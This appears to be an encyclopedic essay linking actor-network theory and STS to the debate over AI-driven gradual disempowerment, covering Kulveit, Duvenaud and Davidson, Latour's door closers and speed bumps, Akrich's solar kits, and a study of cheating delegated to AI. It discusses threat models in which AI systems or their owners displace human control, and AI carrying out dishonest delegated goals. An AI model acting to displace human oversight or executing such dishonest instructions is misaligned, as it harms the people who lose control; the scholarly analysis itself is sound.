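# Distributed agency in actor-network theory and STS, and the question of whether AI or its owners disempower people

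## The question of who takes power from people, and three answers

Distributed agency is the view that an action belongs to an arrangement of people and things rather than to any one of them. A bank transfer requires a customer, a program, a ledger, a payment network and laws that make the ledger binding, and on this view they moved the money together. The best-known version is actor-network theory (ANT), which a small group of sociologists in Paris and England developed during the 1980s. ANT counts both people and things as participants in action. It is part of science and technology studies (STS), the social-science field that studies how people make, use and maintain science and technology.

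The view bears on a newer dispute, about artificial intelligence. Many writers on AI risk think that ordinary people could lose influence as AI spreads, but they disagree about who or what would gain it. Some say the AI systems themselves would gain it (the machine answer), and others say the people and firms who own or direct those systems would (the owner answer). ANT suggests a third answer, that power would lie with a working arrangement of people, machines, firms and rules, and would result from how those parts fit together.

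Here, agency means the capacity to act. Writers differ over what it requires and what can have it. ANT requires unusually little, since anything that makes a difference to what happens has agency. Power means the ability to determine what happens, even when others want something else. Disempowerment means a lasting loss of people's influence over the decisions and institutions that shape their lives. Losing one election doesn't qualify, because the losing party can win the next. People could be disempowered even as they grow richer.

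### The gradual disempowerment argument

The dispute began with an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe mostly involved a sudden break, in which a very capable system outmanoeuvres its makers or many systems turn on people at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any such event.

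They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them could run without people. Firms needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. A culture needed living people to carry it, so a way of life that left its followers unable to feed themselves did not spread far.

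AI then supplies a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions. Nobody has to plan the replacement, because a firm that keeps people in jobs machines do better loses customers to a firm that doesn't, and a state that keeps slower human officials falls behind its rivals.

Institutions that can run without people lose one of their main reasons to serve them. People's deliberate controls over institutions also weaken. A strike is no threat if nobody needs the strikers, and a shopper without wages has little to spend. Losses in one domain spread to the next, since money buys political influence, laws shape markets, and culture shapes what people will accept from business and government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of the end of this process, when people are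 "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The problem in this chain comes from incentives, and no step requires an AI system that wants power. That makes it what writers on AI governance call a structural risk, one that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained the political step in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) on the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud argued that liberal democracy is recent and spread because nations that educated their citizens and gave them a say built better armies and more productive economies. Western states, he said, have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". When machines do the work and the fighting,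 citizens would live on redistribution, perhaps a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), and politics would become a contest over each group's share. Duvenaud imagines 30 or 40 per cent of the population with the time to protest all day, and a government that cannot survive it. Wiblin found it odd that people would lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was the idea. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

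Two or three centuries of mostly Western history is thin evidence for that claim. If states also treat citizens well for other reasons, such as habit, law or the convictions of officials, then no longer needing their labour removes only one reason among several. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI and leave out the people who might challenge the systems along the way.

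### Machines or owners

Wiblin also raised the objection that if people own all the AI systems, then whatever the systems earn goes to people, who become richer and, in a sense, more powerful.

Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but they ended as figureheads. On this account, legal title does not secure control for an owner who neither produces the wealth nor understands the decisions. These cases show that owners can lose control, but they are incomplete evidence for the machine answer because what the aristocrats and kings lost went to other people.

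In the later part of Duvenaud's story, people might live in luxury for a long time beside a machine economy that keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy runs short, and a family on its one acre starts to look "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same resources to run millions of virtual minds. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small rent forever, but he thinks their position would be very weak.

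Under the machine answer, AI systems can take power from people without ruling them like a dictator. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes three categories that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key part in determining humanity's future. Duvenaud's comfortable family is disenfranchised long before anyone dominates it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, adds an earlier stage. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from human values, economically and culturally important work drifts too, even though people still take part in it.

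Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argued in detail for the owner answer in what he called very rough notes on the paper. His objection is that without misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers or operators did not intend, the paper's own reasoning leads to a few people holding enormous power and gives little reason to think that they would lose it too.

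In the economy, Davidson argues, people stop earning wages, but some of them still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If they do earn wages, copying them is cheap enough that competition could push those wages down to running costs, and a state could tax them at more than half anyway. In culture, AI may produce nearly everything on offer, but people with money still decide what to consume. In politics, he accepts that states would have less reason to care for their citizens, but he sees this as a way for capital owners, executives and officials to gain power. He finds no reason in the paper why the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they ruined themselves, when they are few enough to strike a bargain and have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a world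 in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson concedes that a version of the scenario with mildly misaligned AI, which seeks no power but keeps failing to represent people's interests, is coherent and distinct from the usual takeover story. When he tried to build the strongest case for it, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He also grants that the paper describes an unusual way for power to concentrate, since an elite could gain power without grabbing it, just by letting markets and competition run while everyone else loses their place.

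Duvenaud, replying to objectors online, doubted that aligned AI would end races to the bottom, because competition operates on so many levels. He added that companies and bureaucracies have always had to keep some people healthy and content enough to run them, which gave those people at least some bargaining power, and that AI removes this need. So the disagreement between Duvenaud and Davidson depends on the fairly narrow question of whether a small group of very powerful people, with good advice, could agree to end these races.

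Others expect the owners to gain, without going as far as Davidson. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for AI agents, says there is a good chance that, as things stand, the returns from automated labour will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. It suggests redistribution and voting as remedies. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the three richest men are worth over a trillion dollars and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but also that no single company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, which leaves a lot of room for further concentration. Concentration alone is not disempowerment in the sense of a lasting loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also asks for an account of how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

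The right response depends a good deal on which answer is correct. If the owners gain the power, the remedies are checks on particular people. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls for military AI systems with safeguards against taking part in coups, including a rule that extreme actions need several independent authorisations. Davidson suggests a scheme in which the state taxes AI, gives everyone a sum to invest, and lets them withdraw only the returns. But if everyone is losing power, including generals and executives, then checks on those people address the wrong problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose instead to measure how much influence people still have, limit the influence of AI systems, and strengthen that of people.

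The two answers sometimes lead to opposite choices. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent people often are, while Kulveit and colleagues think handing decisions over is how people lose power. Wide access to powerful AI would reduce the owners' advantage but add competitors to the race that Duvenaud fears. Davidson would also leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, and a coup does not. The careers advice from 80,000 Hours partly reflects this difference. *Extreme power concentration* ranks its subject among the most pressing problems in the world, while *Gradual disempowerment* reports disagreement about how serious that problem is and uncertainty about what anyone could do.

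### A third answer, from Paris

Sociologists had been arguing for decades before this over whether machines or people drive social change. STS owes much to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to see scientific facts as products of investigation under particular social conditions. *What is STS?*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes the field as joining two streams of work, one on science and technology as social institutions with their own practices, and the other on their effects and control. ANT came out of the first stream, and the debate over AI and power would fall in the second.

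Actor-network theory was based at the Centre for the Sociology of Innovation at the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris. Michel Callon, a civil engineer with a further degree in economics, joined the centre in the late 1960s and studied the development of electric vehicles. He became its director in 1982 and brought in Bruno Latour, who had already used anthropological methods to study researchers in a Californian laboratory. The centre's biographical notice *Michel Callon* credits Callon, Latour, Madeleine Akrich and John Law, who worked in England, with developing the theory. They first called it the sociology of translation, according to the centre's *Bruno Latour*. Latour died in 2022 and Callon in July 2025.

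Power was a central concern of the theory. Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, began with social orders that had recently collapsed, including the Soviet Union, and asked how they had lasted so long. He proposed to study the great in the same way as anyone else: "Napoleons are no different in kind to small-time hustlers". Law argued that Napoleons' greater power is an effect of how people, machines, texts, money and buildings hold together, so it needs to be explained and cannot also serve as the explanation.

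Law then rejected both the view that machines drive human relations and the view that human relations drive machines. Both views treat machines and people as separate and assume that one drives the other. Law allowed that either may turn out to be decisive in a particular case, but held that only a study of that case could show it. A follower of Law would say that both sides of the AI dispute have answered too early. It is less clear whether this criticism is fair to Davidson, who does argue domain by domain.

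Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, gives the best account of how ANT relates to neighbouring views. He sorts the views of artefacts in technology studies into realist, social constructivist and hybrid, and uses the birth-control pill to show how they differ. All three can agree that greater freedom for women accompanied the pill and would not have come about without it. On the realist view, the pill brought about this change through its own powers. On the constructivist view, a sexual revolution was already under way when the pill was introduced, and people gave the pill a major role in it through the meanings they attached to it and the practices they built around it. On the hybrid view, which is ANT's, the pill does act, but its capacity to act comes from its place in a network of people and things.

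Realists can accept that a technology's effects vary with its setting. Brey's example is a story from the political theorist Langdon Winner about low bridges on Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, and since most Black New Yorkers of the time depended on buses, the bridges kept many of them away from the island's parks. The history is contested, but the argument does not depend on it. If those residents had owned cars, the same bridges would have excluded few of them. A realist still attributes the exclusion to the bridges, because they are the factor most directly tied to it. Constructivists struggle to explain this case, because a bus that is too tall cannot pass under a bridge however people interpret the bridge. They do much better with pink baby clothes, which promote a stereotype about girls only where people associate pink with that stereotype.

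Brey illustrates the hybrid view with a traffic light. As he reads Latour, the light's ability to direct traffic lies in the whole settled network of lamp, power cables, vehicles, asphalt and road users who have learned to respond, rather than in the lamp alone or in the shared convention that red means stop. If road users had not learned to respond, the lamp would still change colour but would not direct traffic.

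ANT is therefore a third position in the sense that it denies that people or things have their powers apart from each other, rather than giving half the credit to each. The machine answer somewhat resembles the realist position and the owner answer the constructivist one, but the fit is loose. Davidson's owners, for example, have power because they hold capital and office, not only because of how people interpret a machine.

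Brey accepted none of the three. He proposed a fourth view, differentiated constructivism, in which he kept the physical and the social apart and aimed to identify what each contributes in a given case. He granted that the hybrid vocabulary reveals similarities between people and things that other vocabularies miss, but he objected to it on political grounds. He argued that if the same terms must describe both the hotel manager who wants the room key back and the heavy weight on the key that prompts guests to return it, then nobody can describe people as responsible or oppressed without describing the key in the same way.

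## What counts as acting when things are counted as actors

Brey objected to describing a hotel key and a hotel manager in the same terms. ANT can do so because it requires very little of an actor, but earlier sociologists required more. Max Weber defined action as behaviour to which the acting person attaches a meaning, so a machine was relevant to action only through what people meant by making or using it. Émile Durkheim thought that material things could affect the speed and direction of social change but could not start it. Latour (2005) quotes both in *Reassembling the Social* to disagree with them.

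### Making a difference

Latour defines an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference. To decide whether something qualifies, he asks whether it makes a difference to what some other agent does, and whether some trial, or test, would let someone detect that difference. By these criteria, a hammer and a company's account books are actors, because driving in a nail with a hammer is a different activity from trying it without one, and running a company with bookkeeping is different from running it without.

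Latour thinks a thing can play a part in an action without causing it outright. It can allow, encourage, suggest, block or forbid the action, among other possibilities, so he isn't claiming that a hammer makes anyone hit a nail. But he doesn't recognize an agency that changes nothing and leaves no trace, and he calls it "conspiracy theory, not social theory" when a sociologist blames a hidden social force without showing how it worked.

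Latour asks so little of an actor because of how he explains power. The primatologist Shirley Strum found that the baboons she studied held their troop together through grooming, favours and alliances, and that no animal could control another's food or water. Latour concludes that dominance built on social skill alone needs constant repair. He argues that human power lasts longer and reaches further because people exert it through things "that don't sleep". A fence or a register of debts, for example, keeps working while the ruler sleeps.

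That is a good reason for sociologists to study things, but a weaker reason to call them actors, since someone could accept all of it and still call the fence a tool. The definition is also very easy to satisfy. The oxygen in a room meets it, because oxygen makes a difference to whatever anyone does there and a trial would soon show this. Knowing that something is an actor therefore doesn't help much in judging how much influence it has, which is what people disagree about when they ask whether AI systems or their owners will hold power.

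### One vocabulary for people and things

Latour borrowed the term "actant" from literary theory for whatever does a particular job in a story, regardless of the form it takes. In a fable, a magic wand, a dwarf or a thought in a fairy's mind can do the same job. In his political example, a writer can say that imperialism strives for unilateralism, that the United States wishes to leave the United Nations, that George W. Bush wishes to leave it, or that many army officers and two dozen neoconservatives do. Latour treats these as four forms of one actant, none more concrete than the others.

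People describe automation in similarly varied ways, saying that AI replaced the clerks, or that the bank did, or that its chief executive did. Each description directs attention to a different party, and Latour would not choose among them until a study had traced who and what took part.

The rule behind this is generalised symmetry, which requires researchers to describe people and things in the same vocabulary. Sociologists of science already followed a narrower rule of symmetry, under which they explained beliefs that scientists now think true in the same way as beliefs that scientists now think false. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, went further in a study of a controversy over the declining scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. He committed himself to explaining conflicting viewpoints in the same terms, staying impartial between the parties, and giving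 up any prior distinction between the natural and the social. He therefore used the same vocabulary for fishermen, biologists and scallops.

Many readers took this to mean that people and things are alike. Latour later denied it and wrote that he had dropped most of his talk of symmetry because of the misreading. He meant only that a researcher shouldn't assume in advance a divide between intentional humans and a world of mere material causes. He accepts that even two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, but adds that "a difference is not a divide". Read this way, symmetry is a rule about how to begin a study and doesn't determine what the study will find.

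### Passing an action on, or changing it

In Latour's terms, an intermediary carries a force or a meaning without changing it, so anyone who knows what goes in can predict what comes out, whereas a mediator changes what it carries. Complexity has little to do with which of the two a thing is. A computer that works properly can be an intermediary, while a banal conversation can become a mediator by taking a turn that nobody foresaw. A thing can also change from one to the other, as the computer does when it breaks down and its owner has to think about what is inside.

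Latour illustrates the distinction with silk and nylon. In his example, silk suggests high social standing and nylon low. If the fabrics merely express a class difference that would exist anyway, they are intermediaries, and any other pair would have done as well. If the feel and shine of silk help to create the difference, so that it might not exist without them, the fabrics are mediators. Latour thinks that most sociologists see too many intermediaries. In his view, faithful transmission is rare and takes extra work.

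The owner answer depends on that rare case, because Davidson's capital owners keep control only if AI systems carry out their wishes more or less intact. Davidson conceded that a mildly misaligned AI is a coherent possibility, and such an AI would be a mediator. But a mediator need not be powerful, since a bad telephone line distorts every message and gains nothing by it.

The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the minimal definition. Latour writes that objects which leave no trace "are no longer actors", but a page later he writes that objects which recede into the background have not stopped acting. A wall that keeps people out every night surely makes a difference even if nobody notices. He seems to conflate whether a thing contributes with whether an observer can see that it does.

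### The citizen and the gun

Latour's *On Technical Mediation* (1994) applies these ideas to a shooting. He later revised it as *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He starts from two slogans in the American argument over gun control. The National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, says that guns don't kill people, people do. In this view, the gun is a neutral tool. A good citizen who picks one up stays good, and a murderer would have killed anyway, only more slowly and messily. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people. Latour calls this claim materialist because it gives the gun itself the power to turn an angry but harmless citizen into a criminal.

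He admits that he has caricatured both sides. His own account builds the action up in steps:

1. A person, Agent 1, has a goal. He is angry and wants to injure someone. This is Goal 1.
2. Something interrupts him. Perhaps he isn't strong enough.
3. He makes a detour and picks up a gun, Agent 2. The gun has a function, which Latour treats as Goal 2. He thinks it makes no difference whether we say that the person enlists the gun or the gun enlists the person.
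4. Person and gun together form a composite, Agent 3.
5. The composite pursues a goal. If it returns to Goal 1, the gun lobby is right and the gun was an intermediary. If it switches to Goal 2, the materialists are right and the person was the intermediary. But it may also pursue a new goal, Goal 3, which belonged to neither. The person only wanted to injure, and now, with a gun in his hand, he wants to kill.

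Latour thinks the new goal is the most common outcome. He calls the change of goals translation, a word that ANT also uses more broadly for the way one actor redefines what others want and comes to speak for them. He adds that the gun changes too, since a gun in a drawer is not the same as a gun pointed at someone. So he thinks the actor was a new one, a "citizen-gun", and that it is a mistake to ask whether the citizen or the gun acted.

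This example supports less than Latour wants. Many guns are made for killing, so the wish to kill could count as Goal 2, in which case the materialists were right. The best argument for calling the goal new is that it combines the person's grievance and victim with the gun's lethal means. But only the person in this composite wants anything. "Holding a gun made him want to kill" describes the same event without a new actor, and a moderate materialist would accept it. The gun also changes differently from the person, since its position and prospects change but it does not acquire a new aim. Latour gives no evidence of how often holding a gun changes what people want, which is a question for psychologists and criminologists.

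Latour's argument is stronger when he adds more parts. A chimpanzee that cannot reach a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt and sharpens it. Latour insists on a plural verb and says that the chimp plus the sharp stick *reach* the banana. Similarly, he says that B-52s do not fly but the US Air Force does, because flying takes a whole organisation of bases, crews and equipment as well as aircraft. In both cases, the action cannot happen if enough of the parts are removed.

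Latour also allows people to name one participant as the prime mover, so long as they remember that it needed the others. This matters for the dispute about AI. If an automated decision required a model, a data centre, a contract and an executive, all four belong in the explanation, but listing them does not settle whether the executive directed the other three.

### Four senses in which things have agency

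By the 2010s, ANT writers had used "agency" in enough different senses that the term needed clarifying. The sociologist Edwin Sayes distinguished four in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014). Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, welcomed Sayes's paper as "very balanced" on a topic that had "created some light and a lot of obscurity". David Banks reviewed the paper much more critically for the sociology website The Society Pages, but he also thought it was one of the clearest descriptions of ANT.

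In one sense, things count as actors because human society depends on them. They make relations between people last beyond the moment. In Banks's example, a well-worn hiking trail directs walkers when no park official is there. This is a weak sense of acting, because the trail need only hold a pattern in place, and hardly anyone would deny that trails do that.

In another sense, things are mediators, which change the associations they enter and are changed in turn. This is the strongest of the four senses as a claim about things themselves, because it implies that nobody could work out the result from people's plans alone. It is also the easiest to get wrong in a given case, since a study may find that the thing changed nothing.

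Sayes also counts things as members of moral and political associations, but he denies that they have morals or a will of their own. He means only that moral choice and politics do not depend solely on logic, norms and the threat of legal sanctions. He rightly calls this largely uncontroversial, so this sense of acting is weak too. He also warns that morality and politics seem to involve purposeful action, and that discussing them in ANT's terms may change what the words mean.

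Finally, things bring together actors from different times and places. Banks mentions Robert Moses, the planner whose mid-century roads still shape how New Yorkers travel to work. This is a weak claim about any particular road, which only has to stay where it is, but a strong claim about action in general, because it implies that nobody ever acts alone, including a dictator or the founder of an AI company.

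The four share what Sayes calls a "minimal conception of agency", in which a thing has agency if it changes something else or the network around it, or helps to bring about such a change. Sayes separates this from intention, subjectivity and free will. He reads ANT mainly as a method for getting researchers to look for contributions they would otherwise miss. This reading answers the complaint that ANT attributes a will to objects such as door handles. It also makes ANT's central claim much more modest, because a method for finding what machines contribute cannot by itself show that machines hold power.

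Sayes notes that ANT writers exclude some things that aren't human from the term "nonhuman", including entities so large that they consist of both people and things. A company is therefore an actor but neither a human nor a nonhuman, so asking whether owners or machines disempower people leaves out at least one candidate, the company itself.

### Collins and Yearley's objection

The sharpest attack on the idea that things have agency came from other sociologists of science. *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) is named after the game in which children dare one another to stay longest in front of oncoming cars. Collins and Yearley thought that their colleagues were daring one another into ever more radical positions, and that ANT had gone too far. They criticized Callon's study of scallops and Latour's paper on automatic door closers.

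Callon describes how biologists hoped to restock the bay by getting scallop larvae to attach themselves to collectors hung in the water. Much depended on whether the larvae would attach. Larvae can't tell anyone what they did, so how does Callon know?

Callon could take the biologists' word for what the scallop larvae did, or learn enough marine biology to check. Either way, his account would rest on the authority of scientific experts, whom sociologists of science had spent some two decades learning to study without deferring to them. Or he could report only what the biologists said and believed about the larvae. That would be good sociology, but it would be a study of people, as Collins and Yearley's work already was, and the agency of scallops would add nothing to it. Machines raise the same problem. Engineers know what a door closer does, so a sociologist who describes its workings is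 either repeating what engineers say or competing with them on engineering.

Callon and Latour (1992) replied to Collins and Yearley in the same volume, in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (Collins was then at the University of Bath.) Callon and Latour took the charge to be that they had revived naturalism, which explains scientists' beliefs by the way nature is, and technical determinism, which explains society by its machines. They answered that Collins and Yearley looked for explanations only in nature or society, and so mistook every move away from social explanation for a return to explanation by nature. They also argued that Collins and Yearley's own explanations treated society as already known, when it needs explaining as much as nature does.

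Callon and Latour wanted to study how nature and society take shape together. While a controversy is still going on, the sociologist has no agreed expert verdict to defer to. Scientists credit the scallop larvae with different abilities, colleagues and fishermen dispute their claims, and the sociologist follows how one version comes to prevail.

This meets part of the objection by showing that a sociologist can write about things without adopting the experts' settled view of them. It also exposes a double standard. Nobody has direct access to people's motives either, so if relying on reports rules out knowledge of scallops, it threatens knowledge of fishermen too. Latour later made a similar point in *Reassembling the Social*, noting that researchers have to devise elaborate and often artificial situations to find out what people are doing.

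But a record of how people came to credit larvae with abilities is still a record of what people did. Once Callon himself says that the larvae made a difference, he needs evidence about larvae, which again raises the question of whose evidence to use. In his later book, Latour suggests looking for evidence while engineers are still designing things, when unfamiliar users struggle with them, when historians reopen the archives, and above all in accidents, because that is when things become visible. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in 2003, people could tell without an engineer's help that something in the machine had made a difference, but they needed engineers to find out what it was.

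This point doesn't invalidate ANT. Historians of medicine routinely rely on modern bacteriology, and their work still has value. But Callon and Latour must give up any suggestion that their method can show what things contribute without relying on the people who know about them. The objection also goes too far when it implies that the method adds nothing, since a researcher who looks for the part that things play will ask experts questions that a researcher interested only in beliefs would not. For AI systems, this dependence on experts is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because the people best placed to say what a system contributed to a decision often work for the company that built it.

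### Intention, understanding and answerability

Latour's minimal definition of agency covers a great many things because it ignores most of what people usually mean by the word. Suppose two men each kill someone with a gun, one by aiming it and the other by dropping it. In both cases the man and the gun made a difference, so both men pass Latour's test equally well. A court would treat the men very differently because only one intended to shoot. Latour can describe this difference, since he gives his agents goals, but his minimal definition does not require him to. Other STS scholars have restored a distinction between people and machines, partly to preserve such differences.

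The minimal definition of an actor also leaves out understanding. An executive who approves whatever a system recommends makes a difference to the outcome, because nothing happens without the signature. So does an executive who understands the recommendation and could overrule it. The definition counts both as actors without distinguishing them, but Duvenaud's argument that owners can lose control while keeping legal title depends on the difference between them.

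Answerability is the most serious omission, partly because Latour writes as though he had covered it. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* concludes its discussion of the gun by saying that the actants must share responsibility for the action. But the discussion up to then covers only what it takes for a shooting to happen. It doesn't follow that a gun can share the blame, since it cannot explain itself, apologise or pay damages.

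Latour (2002) reports a criticism of this kind, that he confuses the functional relations among technical objects with the moral relations people ought to have with one another. He replies that technology and humanity have been mixed up for about two and a half million years. He may well be right, but a long shared history does not give a tool reasons for what it does. Sayes was more candid in answering Banks's review, pointing out that his own paper says ANT makes it impossible to ask which individuals and groups we should hold accountable.

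Part of the trouble may be that the word "account" has two meanings. When Latour calls an object unaccountable, he means that it has left no trace for an observer to record. In law and politics, people are accountable if others can ask them for reasons, and can punish or remove them if the reasons are bad.

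## What happens when a task is handed to a machine

In ANT, delegation means handing a task from people to a thing, or back again. Latour explained it in *Where are the missing masses?* (1992). The title compares sociologists, who cannot find enough social ties to explain why society holds together, with physicists, who cannot find enough matter in the universe. Latour thought the sociologists had overlooked what things contribute, and his first example was a door.

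### A door that closes itself

Latour's example is a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where some historians of science worked. He suggests working out what a thing does by imagining it gone and listing what people would have to do instead. Without a hinged door, anyone entering a walled building would have to knock a hole in the wall, and someone would have to brick it up again. With one, a visitor only has to push gently. The difference in effort is the work that the carpenter delegated to the hinges.

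But visitors forget to shut doors, and in February the heat escapes. The historians could try to train every visitor. They could hire a porter and train only one person, but a porter costs money and may wander off even after two reliable months. Or they could fit a mechanical door closer, which takes some effort to install and very little afterwards.

Once the closer is installed, people have to learn a new way to use the door. If the closer has a strong spring, the door slams, so visitors must go through quickly and keep their distance from whoever is in front. Newcomers who haven't learned this get bloody noses. Latour calls behaviour that a device imposes on people in this way "prescription". A hydraulic closer is gentler because it stores energy from each visitor's push and releases it slowly to shut the door. But the push takes some strength, and Latour's grandmother and small nephews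 could not get in without help. Neither could people with their arms full, who he says are usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees.

When you imagine a thing gone to estimate the work it saves, the result depends on what you imagine in its place. Nobody would demolish a wall twice a day, and if they would hang a curtain instead, the hinges save much less work than Latour suggests. He acknowledged the method's dangers, which Collins had pointed out, and said he used it only to outline how artefacts work.

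The method also measures how much people rely on a thing, which is different from how much power it has. A hospital relies heavily on its boiler, but the boiler doesn't run the hospital. Reliance still matters for disempowerment because it affects how easily people could take a task back. When the door-closer at La Halle aux Cuirs broke, someone put up a note to say it was on strike and beg people to keep the door closed. Visitors now had to close the door themselves, and when Latour walked past, it was open.

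### Seat belts and speed bumps

Latour also describes a morning when he was in a bad mood and decided to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashed and an alarm sounded. He usually gave in after ten seconds, but this time he lasted twenty. So he told his mechanics to disconnect the sensor. In his telling, the engineers then invented a belt that strapped the driver in whenever the door closed. Each new design was a response to the way drivers had got round the last one, so Latour compares studying only the mechanism to watching half the court in a tennis match.

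The engineers would have preferred that people not drive too fast, but a belt could not slow them down, so they settled for one that might keep fast drivers alive.

Latour's speed bump example in *Pandora's Hope* involves a larger change of goal. A university wants drivers to slow down on campus. It can put up a sign asking them to do so for the students' safety, which is a moral reason. A speed bump gives them a selfish reason, because hitting it fast may damage their car's suspension. Latour thinks many more people respond to the selfish reason, at least in France. The chancellor sees that cars are slowing down and doesn't mind which reason drivers have.

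She might mind if she could see further, because a driver who slows down for the students' sake will also slow down where students are crossing a flat stretch of road, while one who only cares about the suspension will speed up again after the bump. So the university has got drivers to slow down at the bump without giving them the concern for students that would make them slow down elsewhere.

Latour describes the speed bump as full of engineers, chancellors and lawmakers as well as gravel and paint, and denies that it is simply an all-powerful person's will imposed on matter. But the chancellor's goal stays the same throughout, and only the drivers' goal changes. Drivers can't argue with the bump as they could with a policeman. In this case, the answer that owners disempower people works rather well. Delegation also keeps the chancellor's decision in force after she and the engineers have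 gone, and a successor who disagrees will have to pay to dig up the road.

### Scripts, and people who depart from them

In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Madeleine Akrich describes how designers guess at the skills, tastes and motives of a device's future users and build it to suit them. Akrich calls the result a script because, like a film script, it lays out a setting and roles for other people to play. Users may play these roles as written, refuse them, or make up their own.

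One of her cases is a solar lighting kit for poor countries, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp. A government agency wanted to promote new sources of energy and create a market for French makers of solar cells. The kit's designers feared that users would damage it by tampering, so they chose non-standard plugs and watertight batteries. They left out a separate switch because it would have given people a way into the circuit, and kept the wires short because longer ones would have reduced performance.

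When Akrich went to Africa to see the kits in use, she found that people had trouble fitting them to rooms of different sizes. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right batteries or tubes. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor had forbidden users to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year to do repairs.

Each of these choices made sense to the designers, whose clients were the agency that donated the kits and the government that received them. Akrich stresses that nobody explicitly set out to exclude the users. People lost control of the lighting in their own homes because others made reasonable decisions without them, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over larger things.

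In French Polynesia, users changed the script. Solar kits there had a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low, because draining a battery shortens its life. People who lost power in the middle of a television programme telephoned the electrician. He soon tired of evening repairs and installed a fused circuit that let them bypass the regulator, so they could finish watching and call him in the morning.

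In the Ivory Coast, the state and the electricity company had a more ambitious script. Villages there had owned land collectively, and elders had allocated it according to need. Before connecting a village, the authorities required its land to be permanently divided into private plots and public land, where the cables would run. The new system recognised only individuals, so villages lost their collective forms of representation. Villagers accepted this because they wanted electricity and expected better teachers, health care and development projects to follow.

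City customers did not always do what was expected of them. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the share of supplied electricity that the company could bill for fell from 93 to 87 per cent in a year. The company suspected illegal connections, corrupt employees and a trade in meters. One type of meter stopped counting if someone tapped it.

Akrich looked for cases like these because she thought a script was easiest to see where a device and its users fitted badly, as often happens when a device moves from one country to another. Her cases therefore show that scripts exist and that people can break them, but not how often people do. She argues that where a device fits well, people stop noticing that anyone made choices about it and the arrangement comes to seem natural, which would make the most successful scripts the hardest to study.

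### Cheating through a machine

Latour's drivers and Akrich's villagers had to live with devices that other people had chosen. Delegation can also change the behaviour of the person who hands over the task. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from 13 experiments across four main studies.

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. A participant watches a die roll and reports the number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Nothing prevents the participant from lying. Over ten rolls, an honest participant in these studies earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

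In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four ways of reporting:

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports, ranging from honest to always six | 50% |
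| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In the second study, with 801 people, one group again reported in person, but everyone else could choose whether to use the program. About half of those with the choice used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that vague instructions make it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that people who would not tell someone exactly how to lie on a tax form may be willing to say "minimize my tax burden" and not check how it is done.

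This can't be the whole explanation. Honesty also fell from 95 to 75 per cent among participants who wrote rules, even though anyone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to spell out the lie. The researchers had not expected this drop.

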